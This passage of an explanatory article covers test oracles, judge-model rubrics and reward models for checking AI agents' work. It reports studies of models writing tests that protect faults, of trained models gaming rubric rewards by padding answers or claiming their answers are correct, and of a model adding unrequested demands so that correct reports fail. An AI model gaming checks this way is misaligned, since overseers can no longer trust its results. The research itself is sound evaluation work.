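| Deletes every record that has a duplicate | 103, 104 | 103, 104 | 104 | Caught by the copy |
| Merges everyone who shares an email address | 101, 103 | 101, 103 | 101, 103 | Missed |

The program that compares neighbouring records gets the original list right, so even a careful person checking that output would have passed it. The program that merges by email address loses Erik every time. The relations detect only inconsistency, so a hundred more shuffles wouldn't reveal this error, and a program that always returned an empty list would also pass.

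To catch the email fault, the tester needs a relation based on new knowledge. One such relation is that adding an invented person with a different name but Anna's email address must raise the number of customers by one. But a tester who thinks of this relation has already realised that families share mailboxes. Barr and colleagues considered finding relations automatically the biggest challenge in metamorphic testing, and people mostly worked them out by hand.

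A correct program satisfies every valid relation, so a violation proves that the program is wrong. Passing only makes a fault less likely. Suppose that 30 of 100 deduplication programs are faulty and the two relations expose 18 of them. The other 82 programs pass, including 12 faulty ones, so a program that passes still has about a 15% chance of being faulty. That is roughly half the original risk, which is useful for a check that takes a few minutes to write. However, the only way to find out how many faults the relations expose is to try them on faulty programs.

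### Oracles written by language models

A language model can write the expected output for a test, or an *assertion* (a condition that the output must meet), even for software that nobody has specified. How useful the assertion is depends on what the model based it on. Mughal and Bilal found that 35 of their 83 studies relied mainly on a written description of the intended behaviour, 17 on the existing code or its tests, and another 17 on the model's own knowledge, which has no counterpart in Barr's classes.

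An oracle based on the code has the same weakness as regression testing. EvoSuite, an older test generator that uses no language model, runs a Java program and writes assertions that expect whatever output it produced. Hossain and Dwyer (2024) point out in *TOGLL* that such assertions can't reveal a bug in the current version. Their tool, a small model that reads the code and its documentation without running anything, caught 1,023 planted faults that EvoSuite's assertions missed.

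Reading the code can still mislead a model. Konstantinou, Degiovanni and Papadakis (2024), in *Can we find bugs using LLM-generated oracles?*, gave four models correct assertions for 24 Java projects and asked whether each was right. The same assertions appeared sometimes with correct code and sometimes with code containing a planted fault. When the models saw the whole class (a unit of Java code) with its documentation, GPT-4o mini accepted 60% of the assertions alongside correct code and 47% alongside faulty code. DeepSeek V3 fell from 55% to 39%, and Codestral, a model specialised in code, from 81% to 72%. All four models were influenced by the program's actual behaviour, although they should have judged the assertions by its intended behaviour.

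The models also inferred the intended behavior partly from names. One test in the study is called "shouldThrowForExistingPath", a name that shows what its author expected. When the researchers replaced such names with "test0" and "var0", GPT-4o mini's accuracy fell by up to 15 percentage points. These models are old, and newer ones probably judge better, but a descriptive name still helps specify the intended behavior for any reader.

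Models can write assertions that contradict faulty code when they are given a test that triggers the bug. *Understanding LLM-Driven Test Oracle Generation* (Bodicoat, Jahangirova and Terragni, 2026) tested two older models on 36 real Java bugs. For each bug, the models received a test that triggered it, with the assertions removed, and had to write a new assertion. An assertion succeeded if it failed on the faulty program and passed on the repaired one. The models succeeded in 41% of runs when they saw only the test, and in 54% when they also saw the whole faulty class.

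Much of the improvement from showing the class's code came from more assertions compiling. With the class, 76% compiled, against 49% without it. Of those that compiled, about 70% succeeded with the class and 83% without it, although the latter may have been easier cases. The study also supplied the input that triggers the bug, and finding that input is often the hard part.

### When a test protects the fault

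Charoosaei, Richter and Papadakis (2026), in *On the Risks of using LLM-Generated Tests for Regression Testing*, measured what happens when a model writes tests for code that is already wrong. They planted small faults in 145 real changes to the Python projects SciPy, Qiskit and pandas, and kept only faults that the project's own tests missed but some other test could detect. Claude Haiku 4.5 saw the code before the change and the faulty code after it, and wrote a test for the changed lines. It could revise the test over up to six turns to make it pass. They then ran each test on both the faulty and the correct code.

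| Outcome | SciPy | Qiskit | pandas |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reveals the fault: fails on faulty code, passes on correct code | 2.6% | 2.4% | 4.8% |
| Protects the fault: passes on faulty code, fails on correct code | 16.9% | 8.4% | 16.9% |
| Passes on both | 64.6% | 69.5% | 41.4% |
| Fails on both | 15.9% | 19.7% | 37.0% |

In one case, the planted fault reversed a check, so calling a function with its default settings raised an error. The model wrote a test that required this error.

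Test generators of this kind normally discard tests that fail on the code they are given, so they would have discarded the tests that revealed a fault and kept the ones that passed only because of it. In 83% to 91% of cases, depending on the project, the test still passed only with the fault present at the end of the history that the team studied. When someone repairs such a fault, the test fails and the repair looks like the mistake. An agent that wrote the faulty email rule for the customer list could create such a test by running its program, seeing 101 and 103, and saving that as the expected result.

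The model was small, the faults were artificial, and the model had little besides the code from which to infer the purpose of each change. The figures are therefore better evidence of how well this way of producing tests works than of the best a model can do.

Tests that pass on both versions are a problem in the wider literature too. Among the studies that Mughal and Bilal reviewed, 38 reported weak or missing assertions, which lead to false acceptance, and 11 reported assertions so strict that they rejected correct behaviour. Weak assertions may be even more common than reported, because only 13 studies checked their oracles by planting faults. Another 52 compared them with known oracles, which can miss an assertion that looks much like a good one but catches nothing.

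### Starting from the requirement

A model that writes a test oracle without seeing the code can't copy the code's mistakes. Ma and Eisty (2026), in *From Business Requirements to Test Assertions*, tried this approach on ten real bugs from one project in Defects4J. For each bug, they compared the faulty and repaired versions, described the intended behaviour in plain business language, and wrote a reference oracle. Five models then wrote oracles from the description, without seeing the source code or example outputs.

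The models' oracles agreed with the reference on 66% to 89% of test cases on average, and DeepSeek-V3 scored highest. Four of the five agreed more with the reference than with the actual program, by 2 to 3 percentage points. All five handled a calendar rule perfectly, but none could handle a rule that chose a number format by counting digits. The researchers found no clear link between accuracy and how ambiguous a requirement was, though with ten bugs they could have detected only a very strong link.

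This is encouraging for a pilot with fairly old models. But the researchers wrote each requirement after seeing the repair, so the requirement described the behaviour that mattered. An owner who has never thought about shared mailboxes won't mention them, so the model would have to account for them unprompted.

### Tests that improve through feedback

Some systems run a model's tests, select the ones that catch the most faulty programs, and generate more from them. *Auditing and Decomposing Feedback-Driven Evolution in LLM Test Generation* (Liang, Gan and colleagues, 2026) examined this approach on 394 programming-contest problems, using two small Qwen models that read each problem and wrote test inputs with expected outputs. On a set of 114 problems, the team compared the expected outputs with those of three programs that the contest had accepted. Where all three programs agreed, the two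 models' expected outputs matched theirs only 28% and 50% of the time.

A common shortcut is to replace the model's expected output with the output of one accepted program. With this shortcut, altering the inputs and selecting the best tests seemed to catch 11.6 and 12.6 percentage points more of the faulty programs. The gains shrank to 2.1 and 2.2 points after researchers ran the selected tests on the other accepted programs and removed any test on which the programs disagreed.

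Most of the removed tests had invalid inputs. If a problem promises that a list is never empty, a correct program may do anything with an empty one, so a different output from a supposedly faulty program isn't necessarily a mistake. Two doctoral students reviewed 300 of the disputed inputs without knowing how the programs had behaved. From their verdicts, the team estimated that about 94% of all such inputs were invalid and about 4% were valid. Disagreement among accepted programs was therefore a good sign that an input was invalid, but discarding every disputed test also removed a few good ones. Agreement doesn't prove that an output is correct, since accepted programs can share defects.

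The small remaining gain didn't justify altering the old tests, because asking the model for new ones, with the same number of candidates, caught 6 to 19 percentage points more of the faulty programs.

Liang and colleagues also tested whether the models learned from feedback. Over three rounds, a model saw which faulty programs its earlier tests had caught. In a placebo version, the model got the same amount of feedback in the same form, but the team had scrambled which test caught which program. On the 114 problems, real feedback lowered the share of faulty programs caught by 6.1 points for one model and raised it by 2.7 for the other, compared with generating fresh tests. The placebo lowered it by 6.2 and raised it by 3.2. On 138 further problems, real feedback beat the placebo by 2.0 and 0.3 points, but the 2.0-point advantage disappeared when the team equalised the number of usable tests.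 The experiment leaves open whether detailed feedback helps, but it shows that a system's results can change over several rounds without the system learning from the feedback's content.

As a next step, the team suggests combining feedback with metamorphic relations. A model would start from an example with a known answer and change it only in ways that keep the input valid and have a known effect on the output. The owner could sort twenty real customer records by hand, including a family that shares a mailbox, and let a model produce hundreds of variations by shuffling and copying rows. The owner's decisions about those twenty records would then determine the expected result for every variation.

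## Criteria that need judgement: rubrics and judge models

The owner wants the payment reminder to be friendly, which no database query or metamorphic relation can establish. But most people can say what makes a reminder friendly or unfriendly. If people can put a requirement into words, it can become a rubric that a judge model applies item by item.

### Writing a rubric

*Cowork-Gym* (2026), a system that builds practice tasks for office agents, links each requirement to a condition for success, the evidence that would show it, a program or rubric item that checks it, and a weight. For "the reminder is friendly", the result might look like this:

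| | Question | Where to look | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Does the message address the customer by name? | Greeting | 1 point |
| 2 | Does it ask for payment politely instead of ordering it? | The sentence that asks for payment | 2 points |
| 3 | Does it avoid blaming the customer for the delay? | Whole message | 2 points |
| 4 | Does it invite the customer to get in touch about any problem? | Whole message | 1 point |
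| 5 | Is it free of threats, such as legal action or debt collectors? | Whole message | Must hold |

A message passes if it satisfies item 5 and earns at least four of the other six points.

Each question is worded so that "yes" is the good answer, because judge models can mishandle negatives. Han and Kim (2026), in *Agreement Without Alignment*, describe a medical criterion that fails any response containing follow-up questions. Two judge models passed a response made up entirely of questions. One of them correctly wrote that the response should fail, but then marked the criterion as met.

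As with requirements, each rubric item should cover only one thing and be answerable from the available evidence. For *Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?*, Peng, Qi and colleagues (2026) collected rubrics from existing benchmarks and discarded about 6% of the items as ambiguous or impossible to verify. Some of these items combined several conditions, and others lacked a fixed reference, for example by requiring the "most up-to-date" information without giving a date.

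The five items still leave out a good deal of friendliness. Consider two invented messages:

> "Dear Anna Berg, invoice 2041 may have escaped your notice. We would ask you to remit $300. Queries may be directed to the accounts department."

> "Hi! Hope the new shop is doing well. Invoice 2041 is still open, so could you pay it when you get a minute? Thanks so much!"

The stiff message earns full marks, while the warm one loses two points for omitting the customer's name and an invitation to get in touch. The warm message still passes with four points, but it would fail if every item were required. The items also don't detect sarcasm or check whether a breezy tone suits a customer who has just complained. An item requiring small talk would reject the stiff message, but also many pleasant ones that get straight to the point.

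### How a judge model applies it

The judge model receives the task, the finished work and one or more items, and answers yes or no to each. An ordinary program then combines the answers. It may require a yes to every item, or add up the weights:

$$\text{score} = \frac{\sum_i w_i s_i}{\sum_i w_i}$$

where *wᵢ* is the weight of item *i*, and *sᵢ* is 1 if the judge answered yes and 0 otherwise.

When an item has an exact target, the judge doesn't have to score it. In *Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards* (2026), the judge only extracts the relevant answer from the response, without seeing the target, and a deterministic function scores it. Similarly, a judge could copy the amount requested in a payment reminder, and a program could compare it with the invoice. The reminder's wording could then vary freely, and a language model wouldn't have to compare the two amounts.

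### BankerVerifierBench

Many requirements for office work are exact, but nobody can write a program in advance to check them. A banker may know what revenue figure a spreadsheet should contain, but an agent could put it in any cell of any file. *Verifying Agents in Rubric-Graded Environments* (Dücker, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) studied how well judge models grade such work.

The study used 24 investment-banking tasks, chosen at random from a benchmark of 100 that take a banker five hours on average. Agents produced spreadsheets, presentations and documents for each task. Two practising bankers independently marked the results against 2,464 yes-or-no criteria, and a senior reviewer settled the labels. The agents' work met 66.3% of the criteria.

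The bankers agreed on 92.1% of the criteria, with a *kappa* of 0.82. Kappa corrects for agreement by luck. Two people who each said "met" about two thirds of the time at random would agree on roughly 55% of the criteria, so

$$\kappa \approx \frac{0.921 - 0.55}{1 - 0.55} \approx 0.82.$$

The team sorted the criteria into nine kinds by what a verifier has to do. The last column gives the share of wrong verdicts from Gandalf, the team's own verifier:

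| What the verifier has to do | Share of criteria | Gandalf's errors |
|---|---|---|
| Recalculate a figure from its inputs | 21.2% | 7.0% |
| Inspect fonts, colours, layout and branding | 16.5% | 16.1% |
| Compare a stated value with the brief or source | 16.2% | 4.8% |
| Confirm that required sections, files and columns exist | 13.1% | 4.9% |
| Trace a value from one sheet or file to another | 9.2% | 15.4% |
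| Check titles, headers and labels | 9.1% | 9.0% |
| Check required disclosures and whether claims fit the analysis | 5.2% | 10.3% |
| Check dates and the order of periods | 5.0% | 7.0% |
| Check signs and totals against accounting conventions | 4.6% | 10.9% |

A verifier that passed everything would be right about 66.3% of the criteria without finding a single fault. The team therefore used the F1 score for unmet criteria:

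$$F_1 = \frac{2 \times \text{faults caught}}{2 \times \text{faults caught} + \text{false acceptances} + \text{false rejections}}$$

This is 0 for a verifier that passes everything and 1 for a perfect one. The team compared four verifiers, all running the model Gemini 3 Flash, on the banking tasks and on 24 personal errands such as managing a calendar and contacting people. Costs are for one pass over all 24 tasks:

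| Verifier | What the judge works from | Banking F1 | Cost | Errands F1 | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gandalf | The files and tools themselves, in any order | 0.864 | $9.81 | 0.955 | $7.68 |
| Archipelago | Text extracted from changed files | 0.852 | $46.73 | 0.842 | $1.53 |
| AutoRubric | A record of the agent's actions | At most 0.852 | $80.92 | 0.934 | $1.43 |
| Agent-as-a-Judge | Files, read in a preset workflow | 0.702 | $53.25 | 0.827 | $12.12 |

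(The two F1 columns aren't comparable, because the errands had a much larger share of unmet criteria.)

Gandalf is itself an agent that works on a copy of the finished files. It decides what to open and calculate for each criterion, and it can't change what it grades. Dücker and colleagues argue that a verifier needs this access because converting a file to text destroys evidence. For example, a spreadsheet cell that shows 500 may contain a formula or a typed number, and only the formula will update when the inputs change. A record of the graded agent's actions doesn't show how the finished slide looks either. AutoRubric, which relies on that record, was wrong about 5.9% of stated values but 17.0% of visual criteria.

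The scores only partly support this argument. On the banking tasks, opening the files gave much higher accuracy than reading extracted text when the model was GPT-5.4 (0.892 against 0.765), but no clear advantage when it was Gemini 3 Flash. On the errands, Archipelago made four times as many errors as Gandalf, but AutoRubric came close to Gandalf without opening anything, presumably because a record of actions shows whether the agent sent a message. A verifier should therefore have access to whatever holds the evidence, which for office documents is usually the file.

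RewardKit, which another team developed separately on the same principle, scored within 0.012 of Gandalf with each of four models. Giving Gandalf written guidance on banking conventions, or access to the agent's data tools, did not measurably change its F1.

Judge models with similar F1 scores can make very different errors. With Gemini 3 Flash, Gandalf passed about 14% of the unmet criteria and failed about 7% of the met ones. With GPT-6.1 Sol, it had nearly the same F1 but passed under 3% of the unmet criteria and failed about 16% of the met ones. Someone checking reminders before they go out might prefer the stricter model, since a wrongly rejected draft only needs to be reviewed again.

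### How accurate judge models are

Peng and colleagues tested 18 judge models on 2,458 rubric items, each paired with an agent's output and a label, agreed on by people, for whether the output met the item. The outputs were research reports averaging 7,100 tokens (pieces of words) and records of coding agents' work averaging 49,400 tokens. They scored each judge by balanced accuracy, which averages the share of met items it got right and the share of unmet items it got right, so guessing scores 50%.

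| Judge | Research reports | Coding records |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 94.7% | 86.5% |
| GPT-5.4 | 91.4% | 89.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 91.7% | 85.0% |
| Kimi K2.6, the best open-weight model | 92.2% | 84.3% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, a small model from 2024 | 51.6% | 61.7% |
| Human annotators | 94.5% | 90.5% |

The best models from the first half of 2026 were thus about as accurate as a trained annotator. However, Peng and colleagues had removed items that called for a subjective preference, so the scores measure how well models judge well-defined facts about long documents. They provide little evidence of how well a model would judge whether a message is friendly.

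The judges made two typical mistakes. One was accepting partial evidence as full compliance. In one example, the judge had to check whether an assistant had kept its hidden instructions secret. The assistant had refused to reveal a password-like key, but quoted the hidden rule to explain why. The judge passed the response because of the refusal. The other mistake was adding requirements that weren't in the item, such as particular wording.

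On average, only 16% of the three leading models' errors overlapped on reports and 21% on coding records, which suggests that it is worth checking a verdict with a different model. Asking the same model repeatedly also helped, but most of the gain came within three to five votes, because further votes can't correct a mistake that a model makes every time. *Rubricon* (2026) found that GPT-5 mini gave consistent verdicts on 97.2% of criteria over eight runs, which is evidence of stability but not of accuracy.

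Asking about several items in one call saves money, but on the coding records every model that Peng and colleagues tried did worse with four or five items per call, often by more than ten points. Gandalf did best with 16 criteria per session and only slightly worse with 64. One likely reason is that Gandalf can go back to the files for each criterion, whereas the other judges had to find everything in one long text.

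### The rubric can matter more than the judge

Asgari, Ying and colleagues (2026) found in *Rubrics Carry the Standard* that when a judge seemed too strict, the cause was usually the rubric rather than the model. They invented 12 cloud computing systems with known security weaknesses, and wrote 24 correct reports about them and 48 reports with one flaw each. A report passed only if the judge answered yes to every check.

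The judge passed 96% of the correct reports when it used six checks per system that the researchers had written, but 4% when it used twelve checks that Claude Opus 5.5 had written. It rejected every flawed report with either rubric. Switching between three Claude models as the judge changed these figures by only a few points.

The model-written checks mostly failed correct reports for lacking things nobody had requested, such as advice on how to fix the weakness. A report had to pass every check, so one such demand was enough to fail it. In a related test, allowing one failed check raised the share of correct reports passed from 6% to 69%.

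When most reports in a validation set contain planted faults, overall accuracy can hide a rubric's tendency to reject correct reports. One model-written rubric passed only 6% of correct reports but caught 99% of flawed ones. Its accuracy is 89% on a set in which 90% of the reports are flawed, so it helps to report the two rates separately.

All the judges in this experiment came from one model family. Gandalf's results show that switching to another company's model can change strictness considerably, so trying another judge is still worthwhile after checking the rubric for requirements that nobody wanted.

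Asking a model to improve its own rubric made the rubric worse. Over four rounds of review, Opus added so many demands to the researchers' checks that the share of correct reports passed fell from 97% to about 6% in one run and 11% in another. Showing Opus 36 reports labelled pass or fail worked much better. One revision raised the pass rate for correct reports from 6% to over 80% while still failing every bad report it had failed before, partly because Opus learned that advice was optional. The revision also added a check for any other real weakness the report had omitted. When Opus then reviewed this rubric without labels, it judged that check too vague and deleted it in nearly every system. The share of reports caught for omitting an unexpected weakness fell from 100% to 25% in one run and 8% in another.

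Asgari and colleagues measure how useful each check is by dividing each rejection equally among the checks that caused it. If two checks fail the same flawed report, each gets half a point of credit, and if they fail a correct report, each gets half a point of blame. They also count the flawed reports that only one check caught. Of 186 checks that models deleted during review, 78 had caught a flawed report that no other check caught, and only two had failed a correct one. The owner could apply the same method to the five friendliness items by labelling a few dozen old reminders.

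### When judges agree with each other but not with people

If several judges disagree about a rubric item, its wording may be ambiguous, and clarifying it might help. Han and Kim tested this, fixing their hypotheses and analysis in advance and recording the plan in their own version-control system, not an outside registry. Five judge models from three companies scored news summaries, medical conversations and chat responses. Claude Opus 5.5 rewrote the clauses on which the judges disagreed most, without seeing any human labels. As a control, it also rewrote an equal number of other clauses.

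On the news summaries, rewriting the disputed clauses raised agreement among the judges from 0.58 to 0.65, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. The control had almost no effect. But the judges' agreement with human experts didn't improve, and the estimated change was slightly negative. On the other two datasets, neither kind of agreement changed by enough to count as an effect under the plan.

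An editor without human labels can't know which meaning people had in mind. If judges disagree about whether an exclamation mark is friendly or pushy, an editor could make them agree by banning exclamation marks, even if the owner ends every message with one. Han and Kim suggest using disagreement to find unclear clauses, and a small set of human labels or the original instructions to decide what those clauses mean.

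### Turning a rubric into code

Judge models are slow compared with ordinary programs, so Dhole, Clarke and Agichtein (2026), in *ExecRubrics*, had models translate each criterion into a Python function once and then scored every response with the code. They tested whether the total score was higher for the better of two responses:

| Method | Medical answers | Arguments | General requests |
|---|---|---|---|
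| GPT-5.5 chooses directly, without a rubric | 64% | 90% | 79% |
| Qwen3-30B judges a written rubric | 52% | 76% | 62% |
| Best of nine sets of programs | 53% | 91% | 75% |

The fastest programs took about 9 milliseconds per comparison, 192 times faster than the Qwen judge. They clearly captured much of what separates better arguments from worse ones. But choosing the best of nine sets after seeing the results overstates how well the programs do, and the nine sets scored between 67% and 91% on the 94 pairs of arguments. The comparison with written rubrics also depends on the judge. Another Qwen model, which scored each criterion from 1 to 10, reached 90% on the same arguments. On medical answers, the best programs did little better than chance.

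The generated function for "cogency" gives points for length, words such as "because", "therefore" and "however", and repeating words from the question, so a nonsensical text of 40 words can get 10 out of 10. Dhole and colleagues warn that a model could learn to trigger such checks, particularly if they were used as training rewards.

Han and Kim also planned to move criteria into code, but their editor moved none of the 75. The editor could choose only from four ready-made checkers, for repeated phrases, cut-off endings, formatting debris and word overlap with the source, and no criterion matched one closely enough for the editor to select it. This doesn't contradict *ExecRubrics*, where Dhole and colleagues let models write any code they liked. Han and Kim say their result doesn't show what happens when criteria do move into code.

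The two studies also apply different standards. A program can rank two responses using only clues that tend to accompany quality, but to replace a criterion it has to judge each piece of work correctly on that criterion. A program that counts "thanks" and "please" might usually rank the friendlier of two reminders first, but it would also pass "Please pay by Friday or we will see you in court. Thanks." as friendly.

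An audit in *Verifiable, Articulable, and Tacit Components of Preference* (2026) found that a program could certify some stated property in every field it covered, but outside code and mathematics such checks applied to only a small share of items. Most press releases, for instance, contain no figure that a program could check against the company's official filings.

People can also rewrite a criterion so that code can check it. For *OmegaUse-OfficeVal* (2026), a benchmark of office tasks, experts rewrote subjective items as observable properties of the document. A coding agent then wrote the checks, and the experts compared each check with its rubric item. This makes grading repeatable, but anything the rewriting leaves out is not checked.

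### Rubrics as training rewards

Developers can also use rubrics for reinforcement learning on tasks that have no answer key. The reward is the rubric score, which is most often a weighted sum.

In a weighted sum, meeting easy items can make up for failing important ones. If the five friendliness items had equal weights and none were compulsory, a warm message that threatened a lawsuit would score 4 out of 5, while a civil message without a name or an invitation to get in touch would score 3. Training a model on those scores would favour the threatening message over the civil one.

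*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) found this pattern in medical advice. After a small Qwen model was trained on a weighted sum, its score on detailed, case-specific criteria rose from 26.6 to 32.1. Its score on separate criteria, written by doctors to check whether the response gets the main decision right, fell from 54.1 to 26.0. In response to "My baby has a fever", the trained model wrote nearly 11,000 characters and met neither of the doctors' criteria for that case. Two other judge models that saw no rubric preferred the untrained model's answers in 66% and 94% of comparisons.

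The researchers could see the incentive before any training. Adding the name of a relevant item to an answer, without discussing the item, raised the reward by 7.3 points. Deleting the most important recommendation lowered it by 0.9 points, about as much as a harmless paraphrase changed it.

Their remedy puts related criteria into groups and gives credit for a group only if every criterion in it holds:

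$$\text{group score} = \prod_{i \in \text{group}} s_i$$

Each group also has a failure clause, such as delaying urgent care, that cancels the group's credit. This grouping raised the score on the doctors' criteria from 26.0 to 36.8, and the detailed score rose to 35.0. The untrained model scored 54.1 on the doctors' criteria, so the grouping recovered only part of the loss. *Cowork-Gym* uses a related safeguard in which breaking an absolute rule caps the total score, much as item 5 does for the reminder.

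Rubric rewards worked better for writing. Training on the ordinary weighted sum raised the same small model's score on a writing benchmark from 49.2 to 64.6, and the judges that weren't given a rubric almost always preferred the trained model. They also preferred it in dialogue, though one did so only narrowly.

A rising total score can also hide a decline in particular qualities. Xia, Xu and Shi (2026), in *Intra-Rubric Reward Divergence*, split rubrics into dimensions and found that scores on some dimensions fell systematically as the total rose. Training favoured the dimensions with the most items. They reduced the problem by comparing responses within each dimension before combining the results, so that a dimension with ten items doesn't outweigh one with two.

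Some models learn to state that their answers meet the criteria. *OPD Before RL* (2026) trained a model to imitate answers written to satisfy a science rubric, and then rewarded it for its rubric scores. By the end, a keyword search flagged 75.2% of its responses for phrases that referred to the rubric or described the response as correct or complete. When the researchers told the same judge to give no credit for such claims alone, the model's score fell from 0.830 to 0.404. A second model, which had first learned from a teacher model's feedback on its own answers, made such claims in only 1.7% of responses and lost almost no points under the new instruction. The judge of the owner's messages needs the same instruction, because a message can call itself "a friendly reminder" and still be unfriendly.

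## Learning a standard from human choices

The owner may reject a reminder that satisfies every item of the friendliness rubric because it doesn't sound like the company. They can't say what makes it sound wrong, but they would make the same choice again. A reward model can learn such a standard from their choices.

The method first worked on behaviour that was easy to recognise but hard to describe. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) wanted a simulated robot to do backflips, but it wasn't clear how to write a formula that rewards them. So they watched pairs of clips, each a second or two long, and picked the better one. After 900 choices, made in less than an hour, the robot could do repeated backflips and land upright. They asked for choices because people compared clips far more consistently than they scored them.

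A year later, *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (Leike, Krueger and colleagues, 2018) proposed the method as a general way to make agents do what their users intend. The proposal assumes that models can learn intentions accurately enough and that judging a result is often easier than producing it.

### From choices to scores

To build a reward model, developers usually take a language model and replace the layer that predicts the next word with one that outputs a single number, the score *r*. Nobody tells the model what the scores should be. It only sees which of two outputs a person chose, so training needs a rule that connects scores to choices. The usual rule is the *Bradley-Terry model*, which two statisticians published in 1952:

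$$P(A \text{ preferred to } B) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r(A) - r(B))}}$$

If A and B have equal scores, the probability that a person prefers A is 50%. If A scores 1.1 more than B, then e^(−1.1) is about 0.33, and the probability is 1/1.33, or about 75%.

Training looks for the scores that make the recorded choices as probable as possible. If the choices are independent, their joint probability is the product of the individual ones. Taking the logarithm turns the product into a sum, and changing the sign gives a quantity to minimise:

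$$\text{loss} = -\sum_i \log \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r(\text{chosen}_i) - r(\text{rejected}_i))}}$$

When A's score is 1.1 higher than B's, a person who chooses A adds 0.29 to the loss and a person who chooses B adds 1.39. The less expected choice, B, also changes the scores more, because the slope of the loss is 0.75 for a choice of B, which narrows the gap, and 0.25 for a choice of A, which widens it. These effects cancel out when three in four people choose A, which is why the gap settles at 1.1.

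Christiano and colleagues corrected the formula by assuming that a rater answers at random 10% of the time. Without this correction, the chance of a mistake is close to zero when the gap is large, but people sometimes press the wrong button even when the answer is obvious.

Suppose the owner compares these two drafts:

> A: "Hi Anna, invoice 2041 for $300 was due on Friday. Could you take a look when you have a moment? Thanks, Maria"

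> B: "Dear Anna, our records show that invoice 2041 for $300 remains unpaid. Kindly arrange payment at your earliest convenience."

The owner picks A. The reason might be the "Hi", the question, the signature or the absence of "our records show", and one choice isn't enough to tell which. Comparing hundreds of choices can separate these possible reasons, provided that the features vary independently. If every draft the owner likes happens to have a signature, the model may learn to reward signatures.

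The model also can't learn anything from the pair about what the drafts have in common. Neither draft explains how to pay, so the choice between them doesn't show that this omission is a fault. Liu and Wang (2026), in *Rubrics from the Task, Verdicts from Evidence*, raise the same concern about rubrics that a model derives by contrasting responses.

The owner makes the choice, but Anna might feel more pressured by a personal note than by a form letter. A model trained on the owner's choices predicts what the owner will like, and if the owner misjudges the customers, nothing in the data corrects the error. To learn how the notes affect customers, the model would need evidence from them.

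### What the score means

Only differences between scores matter, so adding 100 to every score changes none of the predicted probabilities. Since people normally compare outputs for the same task, one could even add a different amount for each task without changing them. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) points out that the training loss depends only on differences within a prompt. If Anna's reminder scores 2 and Carl's scores 3 on a different prompt, Carl's isn't necessarily better.

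The predicted probabilities also need testing on choices the model didn't see in training. If they are off, *Platt scaling* can correct them by fitting two numbers, *a* and *b*, so that 1/(1 + e^(−(a × gap + b))) matches how often the model is right. The size of the gap can also help show which predictions to trust. *WildReward* (2026), which trains reward models on people's everyday conversations with chatbots, found that its model was right on 87% of test pairs when it kept only the half or so with the widest gaps. A person could then check the pairs with narrow gaps.

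The Bradley-Terry model assumes that preferences are consistent (anyone who prefers A to B and B to C prefers A to C), that a single number can represent them, and that it doesn't matter who is judging. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) lists these assumptions and notes that they often fail. *Diffusion Reward Models* (Wang, He and colleagues, 2026) reports that raters agreed only about 63% of the time on one widely used set of conversations from Anthropic.

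Training averages such disagreements. A gap of 1.1 can mean that everyone wavers and picks A three times in four, or that three quarters of the group always pick A and the rest always pick B. Training also discards how strongly people feel. Wang and colleagues cite a proof that training on pooled choices in effect ranks outputs by how often they win, as in a voting method called the Borda count. If three raters slightly prefer a reminder with a joke and the fourth finds it insulting, the version with the joke still ranks higher.

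Wang and colleagues' own model predicts a distribution of scores for each output. When they compared it with repeated human ratings, the distribution had more separate peaks where people disagreed more. A cautious owner could then judge a draft by the low end of its distribution and reject the joke.

Developers can also train one model per person. In *TIGER* (2026), two doctoral students each rated 2,000 research ideas, and three language models rated ideas as well. For each of the five raters, the reward model trained on that rater's own ratings predicted the rater's ordering better than the models trained on the other raters' ratings. This approach suits a standard that belongs to one person, such as the owner's idea of how the company should sound, but few owners will rate 2,000 examples. It also doesn't settle whose standard should apply when several people have a claim, a question Leike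 and colleagues deliberately set aside.

### Setting a pass mark

An acceptance criterion needs a threshold between pass and fail, not just a score that ranks drafts. *Best of mini-N in-loop Sampling* (2025) gets this threshold from comparisons in which raters can reject every option. The model scores each output relative to the choice to reject them all, so an output that scores zero is just good enough for its prompt.

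With an existing reward model, the owner can set the line from labelled examples. *Measuring the Conservatism of Latent Safety Filters for World Models* (2026) gives a simple rule, called *conformal calibration*, for a filter that should let few unsafe actions through. Adapted to drafts, where a high score is good, it works like this:

1. Stop changing the reward model.
2. Collect new drafts from the agent, and have the owner mark each as acceptable or not.
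3. Sort the *n* unacceptable drafts by score, highest first.
4. Choose the largest tolerable chance δ of accepting a bad draft, and round δ(*n* + 1) down to a whole number *k*.
5. From then on, accept a draft only if it scores higher than the *k*-th draft in the sorted list.

Suppose the owner marks 39 drafts as unacceptable and will tolerate a 5% chance that a new bad draft passes. Then *k* is 0.05 × 40 = 2, and the pass mark is the second-highest score among the bad drafts. A new bad draft from the same source is equally likely to take any of the 40 places in the combined ranking. Only the top two places are above the pass mark, so its chance of passing is 2 in 40, or 5%. With fewer than 19 bad drafts, *k* would be 0 and the rule could not guarantee the 5% limit.

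The rule limits false acceptances but not false rejections. If the owner also marked 60 drafts as acceptable and 21 of them fall below the line, the check will reject about a third of the good work. Moving the line can't fix that without letting more bad drafts through, because calibration doesn't improve the ranking, a point *ConformalGuard* (2026) stresses. *ConformalGuard* applies the same idea in reverse, setting thresholds from legitimate cases to keep false alarms below 1%. With 100 examples, the average false-alarm rate was on target, but individual thresholds were often unreliable. The paper recommends using at least 1,000 examples, with full human review until then.

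Scores from different tasks aren't comparable, so first reminders and final demands may need separate thresholds. *SCP-NL2TL* (2026), a system that uses calibrated thresholds for translations into temporal logic, can set one per group, though each is then based on fewer examples. If no threshold meets the target, the system rightly accepts nothing, because the score isn't reliable enough to use.

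The promise also holds only while new drafts come from the same source as the labelled ones, and for one draft at a time. *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) describes the common arrangement in which a system either accepts an output or generates another. If each bad draft has a 5% chance of passing, an agent that can try 20 independent bad drafts has a 64% chance of getting at least one through (1 − 0.95²⁰). The owner should therefore calibrate on the drafts that the agent submits after all its retries.

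### Reward models that reason before scoring

The classic reward model takes a text and outputs a number. Many newer ones write out their reasoning before giving a score or picking a winner, which makes them similar to judge models. The main difference is that developers train reward models on human choices.

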